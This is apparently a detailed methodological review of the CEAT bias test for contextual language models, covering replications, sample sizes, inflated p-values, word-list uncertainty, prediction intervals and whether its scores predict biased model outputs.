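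| Test | Original, random | Original, fixed | Replication, average of pieces | Replication, last piece | 2024 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| C3 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| C6 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| C8 | −0.07 | 0.17 | – | – | 0.18 |
| C9 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| I1 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.89 | – |
| I2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.87 | – |

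Doan and colleagues' results on ten tests differ from the fixed-sentence results by 0.012 on average and by 0.03 at most. BERT's results with 1,000 and 10,000 draws differ by about as much. Guo and Caliskan released their data and code, and new draws from their saved vectors would produce this level of agreement. In their summary of the experiments, Doan and colleagues list the model and the word lists but no source of sentences, so it is uncertain whether they reused those vectors. If they did, the rerun confirms the arithmetic but provides no evidence about other sentences.

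The replication by Husse and Spitz is better evidence because they collected new comments. With the last piece, their BERT results are closer to the fixed-sentence values than to the random-sentence values on all six tests, so BERT's random-sentence results are probably the anomaly, and 0.41 is a safer figure for the career/family test than 0.92. Anyone who quotes a published combined effect size for BERT should at least say which version it comes from.

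### How many sentences a word needs

Studies of averaged word vectors offer some independent guidance. For "once" in the sixth layer of BERT, the figures given earlier were 239.9 for the squared length of the average vector and 254.2 for the variance around it. Averaging n sentences leaves a squared error of about 254.2/n:

| Sentences | Squared error, as a share of the average vector's squared length |
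|---|---|
| 5 | 21% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

Bommasani and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Averaging each word's vectors over more than about 50 sentences did little to improve their match with human similarity ratings.

Gupta and Jaggi (2021), in *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models*, extended the comparison to much more text. They averaged each word's vectors over increasing portions of English Wikipedia, up to all of it (about 54 million sentences after cleaning). They compared the averages with human ratings on two lists, one that tests whether words are similar rather than just related, and one of rare words. On both, the averaged vectors tended to stop improving as the text grew. Gupta and Jaggi present this as a weakness of averaging, since their own method kept gaining from more text. For an association test it is reassuring,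 because it means that a moderate sample gives an average about as good as a much larger one.

Husse and Spitz tested this more directly. They ran the two template-based tests, SEAT and the version by Tan and Celis, on Reddit comments as well, and found bias scores of similar size with 100 and 1,000 sentences per word.

None of these studies pooled effect sizes, so they don't give a minimum number of contexts for CEAT. An averaged vector can stabilise while the spread of the effect sizes is still uncertain, and agreement with general similarity ratings doesn't guarantee stable differences of a few hundredths between names. Guo and Caliskan also leave the minimum to future work. But the limit on pool error leads to a similar answer. When the spread is 0.4, using 1,000 independent sentences per word keeps the error to 0.013 or less, which is small compared with the differences between corpora,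 extraction methods and replications. Beyond that point, adding a second source of text helps more than adding another 9,000 comments from the first.

### A procedure for checking stability

The following steps measure both kinds of error, with the career/family test as the example.

1. **Choose the number of draws from a target error.** Run about 500 draws, calculate the standard deviation S of their effect sizes, and use N = (S / target error)². With S = 0.4 and a target of 0.01, N is 1,600. With S = 0.6, it is 3,600. Draws are cheap once the vectors exist. Husse and Spitz report that the CEAT calculation for BERT took 142 seconds on one processor for the career/family test and 452 seconds for C1, which has 25 words in each set.

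2. **Count the sentences for each word.** Any word with fewer than N sentences will repeat some of them, so raising N increases the number of words with repeats. For these words, S/√N understates the error.

3. **Split the corpus into separate pools.** Keep whole threads together, so that related comments don't end up in different pools and make them look more alike than they are. Five pools with 1,000 sentences per word require 160,000 vectors for the 32 words, half as many as the published design. If some names are too rare to split, resample each word's sentences with replacement many times and repeat the whole calculation on every resample. The variation between the results gives an estimate of the pool error.

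4. **Run the test on each pool and compare the variation with what chance predicts.** Suppose that five pools with 1,000 draws each give 0.41, 0.36, 0.47, 0.39 and 0.44. Their mean is 0.41 and their standard deviation is 0.043. With S = 0.4, sampling alone would produce about 0.013, so the pools differ by more than chance would suggest. Treating all 5,000 draws as independent would give an error of 0.006 for the mean, but the variation between pools gives 0.043/√5 = 0.019, about three times as much. Five pools provide only a rough estimate of the variation, so the five values themselves belong in the results.

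5. **Split the corpus by something that matters.** Pools from random threads show how stable the result is for Reddit as a whole. Pools from different forums, years or types of publication show whether it depends on the kind of text. If the random pools agree but a sports forum gives 0.60 and a parenting forum gives 0.15, an overall value of 0.41 mostly reflects how many comments came from each.

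6. **Use the same sentences when comparing models.** Calculate the difference between two models separately in each pool. A lead of 0.07 that appears in all five pools is more convincing than a lead of 0.56 from a single run with different sentences for each model.

7. **Repeat one pool from the raw text with independently written code.** If all the pools pass through the same script, they can agree closely and share the same mistake. The letter-by-letter ELMo error would have survived any number of extra pools, and a second extraction from the same comments might have revealed why BERT's career/family result was 0.92 in one version and 0.41 in the other.

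## What the standard error and p-value do and do not show

BERT's two conflicting scores on the career/family test, 0.92 and 0.41, both have p-values below 10⁻³⁰. The standard errors imply that each score is accurate to about 0.01, although at least one score must be far off. The standard error and p-value reflect only the random choice of sentences. They don't account for the choice of words or any fault in the extraction.

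### The null hypothesis

Guo and Caliskan define the null hypothesis as "no difference between all the contextualized variations" of the two target sets in their relative similarity to the attributes. Read literally, this would rule out an association in any sentence. The formula tests the weaker hypothesis that the effect size averages zero over contexts. If half the draws had an effect size of 1 and half had −1, the combined effect size would be 0 and the p-value would be 1, even though every draw showed a large association.

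The average also applies only to one set of words, one corpus and one model. For BERT on the career/family test, the null hypothesis is that the mean effect size for these 16 names and 16 attribute words, over random sentences from 2014 Reddit comments, is exactly zero. Rejecting it does not show whether other names would give a similar result.

### Why almost every p-value is tiny

The ratio of the combined effect size to its standard error, which determines the p-value, grows with the square root of the number of draws. For a combined effect size of 0.07 and a spread of 0.4 across draws:

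| Draws | Standard error | Ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 5.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 17.5 | 10⁻⁶⁸ |

Every row has the same association and differs only in N, which the analyst chooses. In a medical trial, a larger sample means recruiting more patients, but in CEAT it means running a loop for longer. The average for 16 particular names will hardly ever be exactly zero, so almost any test becomes significant with enough draws.

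Guo and Caliskan report 112 results, from 14 tests on four models with two sets of sentences. Of these, 100 have a p-value below 10⁻³⁰, including some with combined effect sizes as small as 0.07 and −0.05. With 10,000 draws and a spread of 0.4, any combined effect size beyond about ±0.046 has a p-value that low. Even with the maximum spread of 2, an effect size of 0.23 would be enough. Only three of the 112 results are not significant at the 5% level, with effect sizes of 0.00, 0.00 and −0.01.

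### Ten thousand draws from one word list

Guo and Caliskan describe their calculation as combining "N independent WEATs". The 10,000 draws can reasonably be treated as independent samples of sentences, at least for words common enough that no sentence has to be repeated, but they all use the same words. Measuring the same eight men and eight women 10,000 times would give a very precise average height for those 16 people, but we would learn no more about men and women in general than from measuring each person once.

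If the aim is to generalise to other words, the variance of the combined effect size has two parts:

variance = (variance between word lists) + S²/N

More draws shrink only the second part. Suppose that men's and women's names in general have exactly the same average association with careers, but that individual names vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.015. The context noise in each score is 0.03, as in the earlier example. A tester picks eight names of each kind at random and runs CEAT with 10,000 draws.

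The difference between the two groups' typical scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.015 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.0075. The scores within a draw have a standard deviation of √(0.015² + 0.03²) = 0.034, so the combined effect size has a standard deviation of about 0.0075/0.034 = 0.22 across different choices of names. Its reported standard error would be only about 0.0045. Roughly 97% of such tests would be significant at the 5% level, and about 80% would have a p-value below 10⁻³⁰, even though there is no underlying difference between men's and women's names.

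The published results contain an informal check on real models. C3, C4 and C5 all compare European American and African American names on pleasantness. C3 and C4 have the same attribute words but different lists of names, while C4 and C5 have the same names but different attribute words. With fixed sentences, the combined effect sizes are:

| Model | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
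| BERT | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| GPT | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.01 |

Changing the attribute words lowers BERT's combined effect size from 0.49 to 0.07, a drop of about a hundred times the standard error. Changing the names reverses GPT-2's result, from 0.09 to −0.13, and both scores have p-values below 10⁻³⁰. The p-value from a single test therefore doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of words.

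Psycholinguists have known this problem since the 1970s as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. An experimenter tests many people on a few words, analyses only the variation between people, and draws a conclusion about words in general. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect and found that tests which allow for variation in only people or only words can, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Wolsiefer, Westfall and Judd (2016), in *Modeling stimulus variation in three common implicit attitude tasks*, noted that research on implicit attitudes, the field that produced the IAT, had not applied this lesson.

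Word choice also appears to matter little in the IAT itself. *The good and the bad* (Axt, Feng and Bar-Anan, 2021) compared 64 positive and negative words across 13 IATs with over 60,000 participants and found that they gave similar measurement quality. This is less reassuring for CEAT, because people taking an IAT are told which category each word belongs to and can ignore its other meanings. A model gets no such instruction, so everything that affects a word's vector can affect the score.

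The ordinary WEAT is less vulnerable to this problem because, under its permutation test, a large difference between the groups isn't significant if the names within each group vary just as much. CEAT's pooled p-value doesn't involve a comparison with the variation within groups. The two p-values therefore measure different things, and a CEAT p-value of 10⁻³⁰ is not stronger evidence than a WEAT p-value of 0.001.

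### A null simulation and a Bayesian alternative

Short word lists can produce large effect sizes by chance in the ordinary WEAT too. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak simulated this with eight target words in each group and eight attribute words in each set, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 cosines. They drew every cosine from the same normal distribution, so any association in the data arose by chance. The distribution had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08, about what they had observed for neutral words.

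As an illustration, they deliberately chose an unusual case with an effect size of 1.27. Its permutation p-value was 0.0086, but a plot of the underlying values showed nothing striking apart from a few outliers. They then generated 10,000 new datasets in the same way and reported that about 38% had an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27. They argue that such a score is therefore weak evidence of bias.

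The 38% figure is almost certainly a mistake. Under the design they describe, the 16 association scores are independent draws from one normal distribution, and the effect size converts directly to the t statistic of a standard two-group test:

t = ES × √(14 / (4 − ES²))

An effect size of 1.27 gives t = 3.08, and with 14 degrees of freedom, chance produces a value at least that extreme in 0.8% of samples. This agrees with their own permutation p-value. The axis on their plot of simulated effect sizes also extends to 5, although the WEAT can't exceed 2, so their code may have calculated something else. The same conversion gives the correct shares for other thresholds:

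| Effect size at least this far from 0 | Eight words per group | Two words per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 60% |
| 1.27 | 0.8% | 37% |

Their warning holds in a milder form. With eight names in each group and no real difference between the groups, about one test in eight produces an effect that counts as large by Cohen's labels.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak blame "pre-averaging", the step that turns each word's 16 cosines into one score. Averaging does reduce the spread. In their simulation, the standard deviation falls from 0.08 for the cosines to 0.04 for the scores. With 32 attribute words per set, the scores' standard deviation would be 0.02, and the same gap between the groups would give a larger effect size. Effect sizes from tests with attribute lists of different lengths are therefore hard to compare.

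Averaging does not create false significance. In their example, the two groups' mean scores differ by 0.049. Testing that difference directly on the 256 cosines gives a standard error of 0.02 and a p-value of about 0.015, while their permutation test gave 0.011. In real embeddings, all 16 of a name's cosines depend on that name's vector, so it is safer to base a claim about names on one score per name, because treating the cosines as separate observations would overstate the evidence.

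Their alternative is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which combines a rough prior belief about each quantity with the data. It models the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between each target word and each attribute. The attributes fall into four categories: those stereotypically associated with the target word, those from a different stereotype, neutral words, and ordinary words about people. Each target word has its own average distance to each category, and these averages vary around an overall average for the category. The model gives a range of plausible values for each word's averages and for the overall averages.

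The ranges were wide. For the math/arts lists in vectors trained on Reddit, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found no systematic difference between the categories. For flowers and insects, the associated words were only slightly closer than the neutral ones. For one set of gender words in the Reddit vectors, stereotypes about the same gender and about the opposite gender both had distances of about 0.6, compared with 0.9 for the control words. A WEAT could not have shown this because it has no control words.

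These results don't refute the WEAT findings. The researchers mostly judged differences by whether two ranges overlapped, which they admit is crude, since ranges can overlap even when the difference is clear. The model also probably still understates the uncertainty, because it has no separate effect for each attribute word even though the same few attributes recur for every target word.

All of this work used static embeddings. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak say that the method could extend to contextual models but that nobody has yet done this. They note that CEAT examines a distribution of effect sizes but still standardises averaged scores and ends in a single number. Their points about short lists, missing controls and list length also apply to CEAT, because every draw is a WEAT, but their objection to the permutation test does not, because CEAT's pooled p-value doesn't use one.

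### When fixed words are the right choice

CEAT's defenders can answer much of this by pointing out that the method estimates an average over contexts, and that keeping the words fixed is legitimate for that purpose. A researcher can ask which of two models has the stronger association on the standard career/family list, or whether retraining a model has changed its score, without treating the words as a random sample of all possible words. Some lists also cover nearly all the words of interest. For example, a test of "he" and "she" doesn't need to generalise to other pronouns of the same kind.

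The reply fails when the conclusion is about groups of people. Guo and Caliskan conclude that these models' strongest biased associations are with people who belong to more than one minority group. Their evidence for African American women comes from a short list of stereotypes and 12 names, including Aisha, Latoya and Yvette. They treat the names as representative of a larger population, so the uncertainty in their conclusion has to include uncertainty from the choice of names.

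### Reporting the spread

Even when fixed words are appropriate, a combined effect size and a p-value leave out how much the effect varies. Medical researchers have the same problem when they pool trials. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, stress that a confidence interval shows how precisely the analyst has estimated the mean, and is not a measure of how much the effects differ. They recommend a 95% prediction interval, the range expected to contain the true effect in 95% of comparable studies:

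mean ± t × √(between-study variance + standard error²)

Here t is close to 1.96 when there are many studies. In one of their examples, exercise programmes for heart patients improved a quality-of-life score by an average of 7.4 points, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 10.3, but the prediction interval ran from an improvement of about 20 points to a worsening of about 5. They also suggest reporting the share of studies in which the effect would be large enough to matter. In this example, it was 65% for a meaningful benefit and 2.6% for a meaningful harm.

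For CEAT, suppose that the combined effect size is 0.30, the standard deviation between draws is 0.40 and N is 10,000. The standard error is 0.40/100 = 0.004, so the confidence interval is 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.004, or about 0.29 to 0.31. The prediction interval is

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.40² + 0.004²) = 0.30 ± 0.78

or about −0.48 to 1.08. If the draws are roughly normally distributed, the full report would look like this:

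| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Combined effect size | 0.30 |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 0.29 to 0.31 |
| Standard deviation of the draws | 0.40 |
| 95% prediction interval for a new draw | −0.48 to 1.08 |
| Share of draws below 0 | 23% |
| Share of draws above 0.5 | 31% |

Making a million draws would narrow the confidence interval to a tenth of its width but leave every other row almost unchanged. Nearly a quarter of the draws show an effect opposite to the overall direction, and readers could not infer this from the p-value, which is below 10⁻¹²⁰⁰.

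With thousands of draws, it is better to read the range and the shares directly from the results. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles don't require a normal distribution, and they stay within the limits of the effect size, while an interval from the formula may go past them. For example, ELMo's combined effect size on I4, which compares the names of Mexican American women and European American men, is 1.51. With a spread of 0.4, its prediction interval would extend to 2.29, above the maximum possible effect size of 2.

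A histogram would also show if the draws formed two clusters, which a mean and standard deviation would not. Guo and Caliskan print histograms for I4 in ELMo and GPT-2, and keep the others in their online repository. Studies that rerun CEAT should publish at least the quantiles for every test.

The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is another useful summary. Vuorre, Kay and Bolger (2026), in *Communicating causal effect heterogeneity*, cite a rule of thumb from earlier work that variation deserves attention once this ratio reaches 0.25. In the CEAT example it is 1.33. They also warn that estimates of spread are themselves uncertain, which hardly matters with 10,000 draws but matters a great deal for an interval based on five corpora or six word lists. *Random effects meta‐analysis*, a study of how often such intervals contain the true value, recommends reporting both kinds of interval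 but interpreting them with caution in some situations. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution even when a method has the right coverage on average.

A prediction interval for draws covers new sentences for the same words from the same corpus, but it does not predict what would happen with new names.

### Including uncertainty about the words

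To resample the word lists, the tester picks eight names at random from each group, with replacement, so some names can appear more than once and others not at all. They do the same with the attribute words, then recalculate the combined effect size without running the model again. After a thousand repetitions, the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the results form an approximate confidence interval.

Resampling understates the variance of a group's mean by about one eighth when each list has only eight words. Repeated names also make a group look more uniform than it is, which can inflate the effect size.

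Permuting the target labels applies the WEAT's own permutation test to the combined effect size. The tester recalculates it for each of the 12,870 possible groupings of the names, and the two-sided p-value is the share of groupings that score at least as far from zero as the real one. Each grouping must stay the same across all the draws, because shuffling the names separately in every draw would average out the differences between the names and make the p-value tiny again.

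The three constructed draws, with two words in each group, have a combined effect size of 0.68. The six possible groupings of the words give 0.68, 0.51, 0.37, −0.37, −0.51 and −0.68. Two of the six are at least as far from zero as the real result, so p = 2/6 = 0.33. With two words per group, the p-value cannot be lower than this, however many draws there are. With eight per group, the minimum is 2/12,870, or about 0.00016. The test still treats the attribute words as fixed, and it gives a p-value but no range for the effect.

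**A multilevel model.** This treats the names, the attribute words and the contexts as three sources of random variation:

cosine = baseline + β × group × attribute type + name effects + attribute-word effects + context effects + residual

Group is ½ for the first set of names and −½ for the second, and attribute type is coded the same way. With this coding, β is the difference between the two groups' mean association scores, which is the numerator of the effect size. The name effects must include how much more strongly each name is associated with career than with family, and the attribute-word effects must include how much more strongly each word is associated with male than with female names. A model that only lets some names have higher cosines overall would miss this variation, because a name's overall level cancels out of its association score.

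Suppose that β is 0.04 and that the names' leans have a standard deviation of 0.015 within each group. For each attribute word, one can also calculate the gap between its average cosines with the two groups of names. Suppose that these gaps have a standard deviation of 0.02 within each attribute set. With eight words in every set, the standard error of β is about

√(0.015² × (1/8 + 1/8) + 0.02² × (1/8 + 1/8)) = 0.0125

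and β is 3.2 standard errors from zero. If only the contexts counted as random, the standard error after 10,000 draws would be 0.00015, and β would be 267 standard errors from zero. The association is significant either way, but only the larger standard error supports a claim about other words.

Vuorre and colleagues apply models of this kind to experiments in which both people and stimuli vary, so the software already exists. The main difficulty is that psychologists chose typical test words rather than sampling at random, so the model's "other words" are words that someone might have chosen in the same way. Eight words per set also give only a rough estimate of how much words vary. A researcher publishing a claim about groups of people should at least add the permutation test, because it takes little computation and needs few assumptions.

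### Negative scores

Of the 112 published combined effect sizes, 25 are negative, and 18 of those are from GPT-2. A negative score means the association runs opposite to the direction implied by the order of the word sets. Sometimes that order is arbitrary. For example, Guo and Caliskan compared European American men's and women's names on pleasantness, and ELMo scored −0.49. This means only that the women's names were closer to the pleasant words, and the score would have been 0.49 if the women's names had been listed first.

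Contexts that go against the stereotype can't fully explain reversed effects in tests with a predicted direction, although Guo and Caliskan attribute the reversals to them. On C2, which tests whether musical instruments are more pleasant than weapons, the effect size with the fixed sentences is 1.59 for ELMo, 0.54 for BERT and 1.09 for GPT, but −0.21 for GPT-2. All four models received the same sentences, so the reversal must come from GPT-2 or from how its vectors were measured.

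Measurement is the more likely cause. GPT-2 is unlikely to have learned from web text that weapons are more pleasant than instruments, and its ordinary WEAT score on this test turned positive when Ono and colleagues whitened the vectors. If a model fails a test with a known answer, its negative scores on race or gender are weak evidence of a reversed stereotype, and equally weak evidence that the model is unbiased.

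Many draws can also be positive even when their average is negative. With 1,000 draws, GPT-2's score on I1 was 0.05 with a p-value of 0.06, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 to 1.0 across draws. If the standard deviation on I4 is similar, more than a third of GPT-2's draws on that test are positive, although its combined effect size is −0.32. An application that used these vectors would then encounter the stereotype in many contexts and its reverse in others. Averaging across tests can also cancel opposite results, since a model that scored −0.32 on one test and 0.32 on another would look neutral.

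## What the measure has found and whether it predicts behaviour

Guo and Caliskan ran CEAT on ELMo, BERT, GPT and GPT-2, all released in 2018 or 2019. They used ten WEAT tests (C1 to C10) and four new tests (I1 to I4) of stereotypes about African American and Mexican American women. The four models are now mostly of historical interest, but later studies still start from the results. The table gives the fixed-sentence scores, because BERT's random-sentence scores are probably an anomaly. The last two rows average the absolute values of the scores.

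| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, flowers/insects and pleasantness | 1.35 | 0.64 | 1.01 | 0.21 |
| C2, instruments/weapons and pleasantness | 1.59 | 0.54 | 1.09 | −0.21 |
| C6, career/family | 1.31 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| C8, science/arts | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| I1, African American women | 1.25 | 0.98 | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| I4, Mexican American women | 1.43 | 0.58 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
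| Average size, all 14 tests | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Average size without C1 and C2 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Guo and Caliskan rank ELMo as the most biased model, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. ELMo's first place is well supported, since it has the highest score on 13 of the 14 tests. Guo and Caliskan use test I4 to illustrate how far models can differ, with random-sentence scores of 1.51 for ELMo and −0.32 for GPT-2.

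The order of GPT and GPT-2 is much less certain. GPT's average is higher only because it strongly associates flowers and musical instruments with pleasantness, which nobody considers a harmful bias. On the other twelve tests, GPT-2's scores are slightly larger in absolute value, though more of them are negative. The same is true of the random-sentence scores, which average 0.12 for GPT and 0.18 for GPT-2 on those twelve tests.

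### The intersectional tests

The four new tests support the paper's other main conclusion, that the strongest biases concern people who belong to more than one minority group. The tests take their attribute words from a study by the psychologists Negin Ghavami and Letitia Anne Peplau, who asked people to list stereotypes of various groups. I2 and I4 use only "emergent" stereotypes, which people attach to a combination of race and gender but not to either one alone. For Mexican American women these are "cook", "curvy", "feisty", "maids", "promiscuous" and "sexy". I4 compares them with words such as "rich", "tall" and "successful", which people associate with European American men.

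ELMo and BERT score high on these tests, but the design favours high scores. I4 uses words that people chose because they fit one group or the other, while the race tests C3 to C5 use general pleasant and unpleasant words. A larger score on I4 may therefore reflect more closely matched words instead of a stronger bias against Mexican American women. The groups in I4 also differ in both gender and ethnicity, so the score can't separate the effect of gender from that of ethnicity.

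In an appendix, Guo and Caliskan separate the effects of gender and ethnicity by comparing every pair of six groups on the same attribute words. On career and family, ELMo's random-sentence score for European American men is 1.15 against European American women, 1.14 against Mexican American women and 0.01 against Mexican American men, so the whole association is with gender. On pleasantness, the score for European American men against Mexican American women is −0.82, so the women's names are closer to the pleasant words. These results don't contradict I4, but they show that the size of an intersectional bias depends heavily on the attribute tested.

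### Does contextualisation explain the ranking?

Guo and Caliskan noted that neither model size nor the amount of training text explains the order. All four models have between 94 and 117 million parameters, and GPT was trained on less text than BERT but scored lower. Guo and Caliskan suggest that the cause is contextualisation, or how much a word's vector changes from sentence to sentence. Ethayarajh had found that, after a correction for anisotropy, a word's vectors resemble one another most in ELMo, less in BERT and least in GPT-2. On this account, a highly contextual model fits each vector so closely to its sentence that it retains fewer general stereotypes.

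The evidence for a link between CEAT scores and contextualisation is weak. Ethayarajh did not study GPT, so only three models have both a CEAT score and a measure of contextualisation, and three models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

The same pattern also has a simpler explanation. Context noise shrinks every effect size, so a highly contextual model would score low even if its stereotypes were as strong as those of a less contextual model.

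If two models differed only in noise, and the noise affected all the word lists about equally, one model's scores would be a roughly constant fraction of the other's. BERT fits this pattern fairly well, with scores between 28% and 47% of ELMo's on C1, C2 and C6 to C9. GPT does not, since it has 75% of ELMo's score on flowers and insects but only 8% on career and family. Noise also can't explain GPT-2's negative scores, because it moves an average toward zero but not past it.

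Averaging each word's vectors over several sentences removes much of the noise, so it tests the noise explanation more directly. Ono and colleagues did this and found career/family effect sizes of 0.99 for BERT and 0.30 for GPT-2, compared with CEAT scores of 0.41 and 0.34. Averaging therefore seems to have more than doubled BERT's score, as expected if noise had lowered it, but hardly changed GPT-2's. GPT-2's score nearly doubled, to 0.59, when they corrected for anisotropy. The two studies used different text, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that BERT and GPT-2 score low for different reasons.

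Two newer models also break the pattern. Husse and Spitz added OPT and BLOOM and concluded that bias scores no longer had any apparent correlation with contextualisation. Their CEAT results suggest another reading of the ranking:

| Model | Flowers/insects | Average size of the other seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 1.32 | 0.99 |
| BERT | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| OPT | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
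| BLOOM | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In the models with low bias scores, CEAT also barely detects that flowers are more pleasant than insects. BLOOM's score of 0.00 on career/family is therefore weak evidence of fairness, and the ranking partly reflects how well CEAT works on each model. The original GPT is an exception because it scores above 1 on both flowers and instruments but only 0.11 on career/family. Its low score is the most credible evidence of a weak stereotype in any of these models.

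Husse and Spitz also checked whether CEAT agrees with the template test that uses the inserted word's vector. Across their eight tests, scores from the two methods correlated at 0.79 in ELMo, 0.75 in BLOOM, 0.62 in BERT and 0.54 in OPT, but only 0.08 in GPT-2. These correlations are imprecise because they come from eight tests. Both methods also use cosine similarity, so they can agree and still share the same faults. Finding out whether the scores mean anything outside the vectors requires looking at what the models produce.

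### Toxicity and sentiment in 19 models

Researchers call CEAT an intrinsic measure because it uses a model's internal vectors, while extrinsic measures use its outputs. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the two kinds of measure agree across 19 models, including several sizes of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3.

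They first calculated a CEAT score for each group on its own, such as Muslims or Christians, to see whether words for that group were closer to pleasant or to unpleasant words. They then took the variance of the scores across all the groups in a category (gender, race or religion). A model that treated every group alike would have a variance of zero. They did the same for four measures of output:

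- how often a toxicity classifier built on the model wrongly flags harmless comments that mention the group
- how often a hate speech classifier does so
- how toxic the model's text is when it continues a Wikipedia sentence about the group
- how positive or negative that text is

The first figure in each cell below is the correlation with the usual CEAT score. The second is the correlation after the researchers replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with 20 "anti-toxic" words, such as "thank" and "hope", and 20 toxic ones, such as "idiot" and "garbage".

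| Output measure | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| Hate speech classifier | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 → −0.46 | 0.67 → −0.18 | −0.42 → 0.38 |

With the usual words, CEAT predicted the outputs poorly. The nine correlations with toxicity average 0.11. Of all twelve correlations, only the one for race and sentiment, at 0.67, is large enough to be significant at the 5% level. Cao and colleagues conclude that practitioners should be careful about using intrinsic measures instead of testing the outputs.

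The toxic words raised the average correlation with toxicity from 0.11 to 0.39. Eight of the nine correlations rose and the ninth stayed the same. The correlations with sentiment fell for gender and race, which makes sense because the new words no longer matched sentiment. This is the best evidence that CEAT's poor record comes partly from mismatched word lists. It is not conclusive, because the researchers picked the toxic words by hand from the dataset behind the toxicity classifier, after seeing the first results.

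The individual correlations are also very uncertain. Seven of the 19 models were unsuitable for generating text, so the last two rows cover only 12. With 12 models, a correlation of 0.21 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. Several of the 12 are different sizes of the same model, which adds to the uncertainty. The study therefore can't rule out a moderate relationship.

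Taking the variance also loses the direction of the bias, so a model that favours men over women has the same variance as one that favours women over men by the same amount. The results don't test the ordinary combined effect size, which compares two groups directly.

For stereotypes, Cao and colleagues used a different intrinsic measure, StereoSet, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to an alternative. Its correlations with stereotypes and disrespect in generated text ranged from −0.32 to 0.10. Difficulty predicting outputs is therefore not unique to CEAT or to cosine similarity.

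### RoBERTa before and after debiasing

When two models get different scores, the cause may be bias or any other difference between them, including anisotropy and context noise. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* avoids much of this problem by comparing versions of a single model, RoBERTa. The researchers trained it for two tasks, with and without changes to the training data meant to reduce gender bias, and trained each version with ten random seeds. They then ran CEAT on the career/family test with 10,000 Reddit sentences per word.

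One task was to predict a person's occupation from a short biography. For each occupation, the researchers measured how much more often the model was right about women than about men, then correlated this gap with the percentage of women in the occupation. A correlation of 0 means that the model's errors do not follow the gender balance of occupations. They also trained a separate classifier to recover a person's gender from the vectors, and scored how easily it did so:

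| Training data | CEAT | Ease of recovering gender | Output bias | Output bias after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating examples | 0.29 | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by removing examples | 0.22 | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 0.23 | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Removing examples to balance the data cut the output bias by more than half, while the CEAT score stayed at 0.22. The score should not have fallen, because CEAT is an intrinsic measure and the bias remained in the model's internal vectors. The researchers tested this by freezing the vectors and retraining only the final layer, which turns vectors into predictions, on the original data. Most of the output bias came back, as the last column shows.

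The last row is harder to defend because removing names and gendered words made gender much harder to recover from the vectors but did not change the CEAT score. Across all the occupation models, CEAT scores explained at most 8% of the variation in any measure of output bias.

The other task was coreference, or working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was busy", the pronoun refers to the physician. A biased model makes more mistakes when "he" becomes "she". Adding copies of the training sentences with the genders swapped reduced the gap in accuracy from 6.6 points to 2.3, and the CEAT score fell from 0.35 to 0.27. CEAT moved in the right direction here and explained about 25% of the variation in the gap, while the ease of recovering gender explained 82%. After the final layer was retrained, CEAT explained 0.5% and the ease of recovering gender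 explained 71%.

The ease of recovering gender was therefore the better indicator, and the researchers mention two possible reasons. They measured it on text from the task itself, but used Reddit comments for CEAT. It also measures only gender, while the names used in CEAT, such as "Sarah", carry information about class and culture too. When they repeated the occupation experiment with another model, DeBERTa, neither measure was a good indicator. Before retraining, CEAT explained at most 15% of the variation in any output measure, and the ease of recovering gender at most 8%.

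Two choices in the analysis may also have weakened CEAT's results. The researchers used only the career/family test, because it was the only one that detected a bias in the original RoBERTa. They also dropped the 5% to 10% of results whose CEAT score was not significant. Those were probably the scores closest to zero, and leaving out one end of a range tends to lower a correlation.

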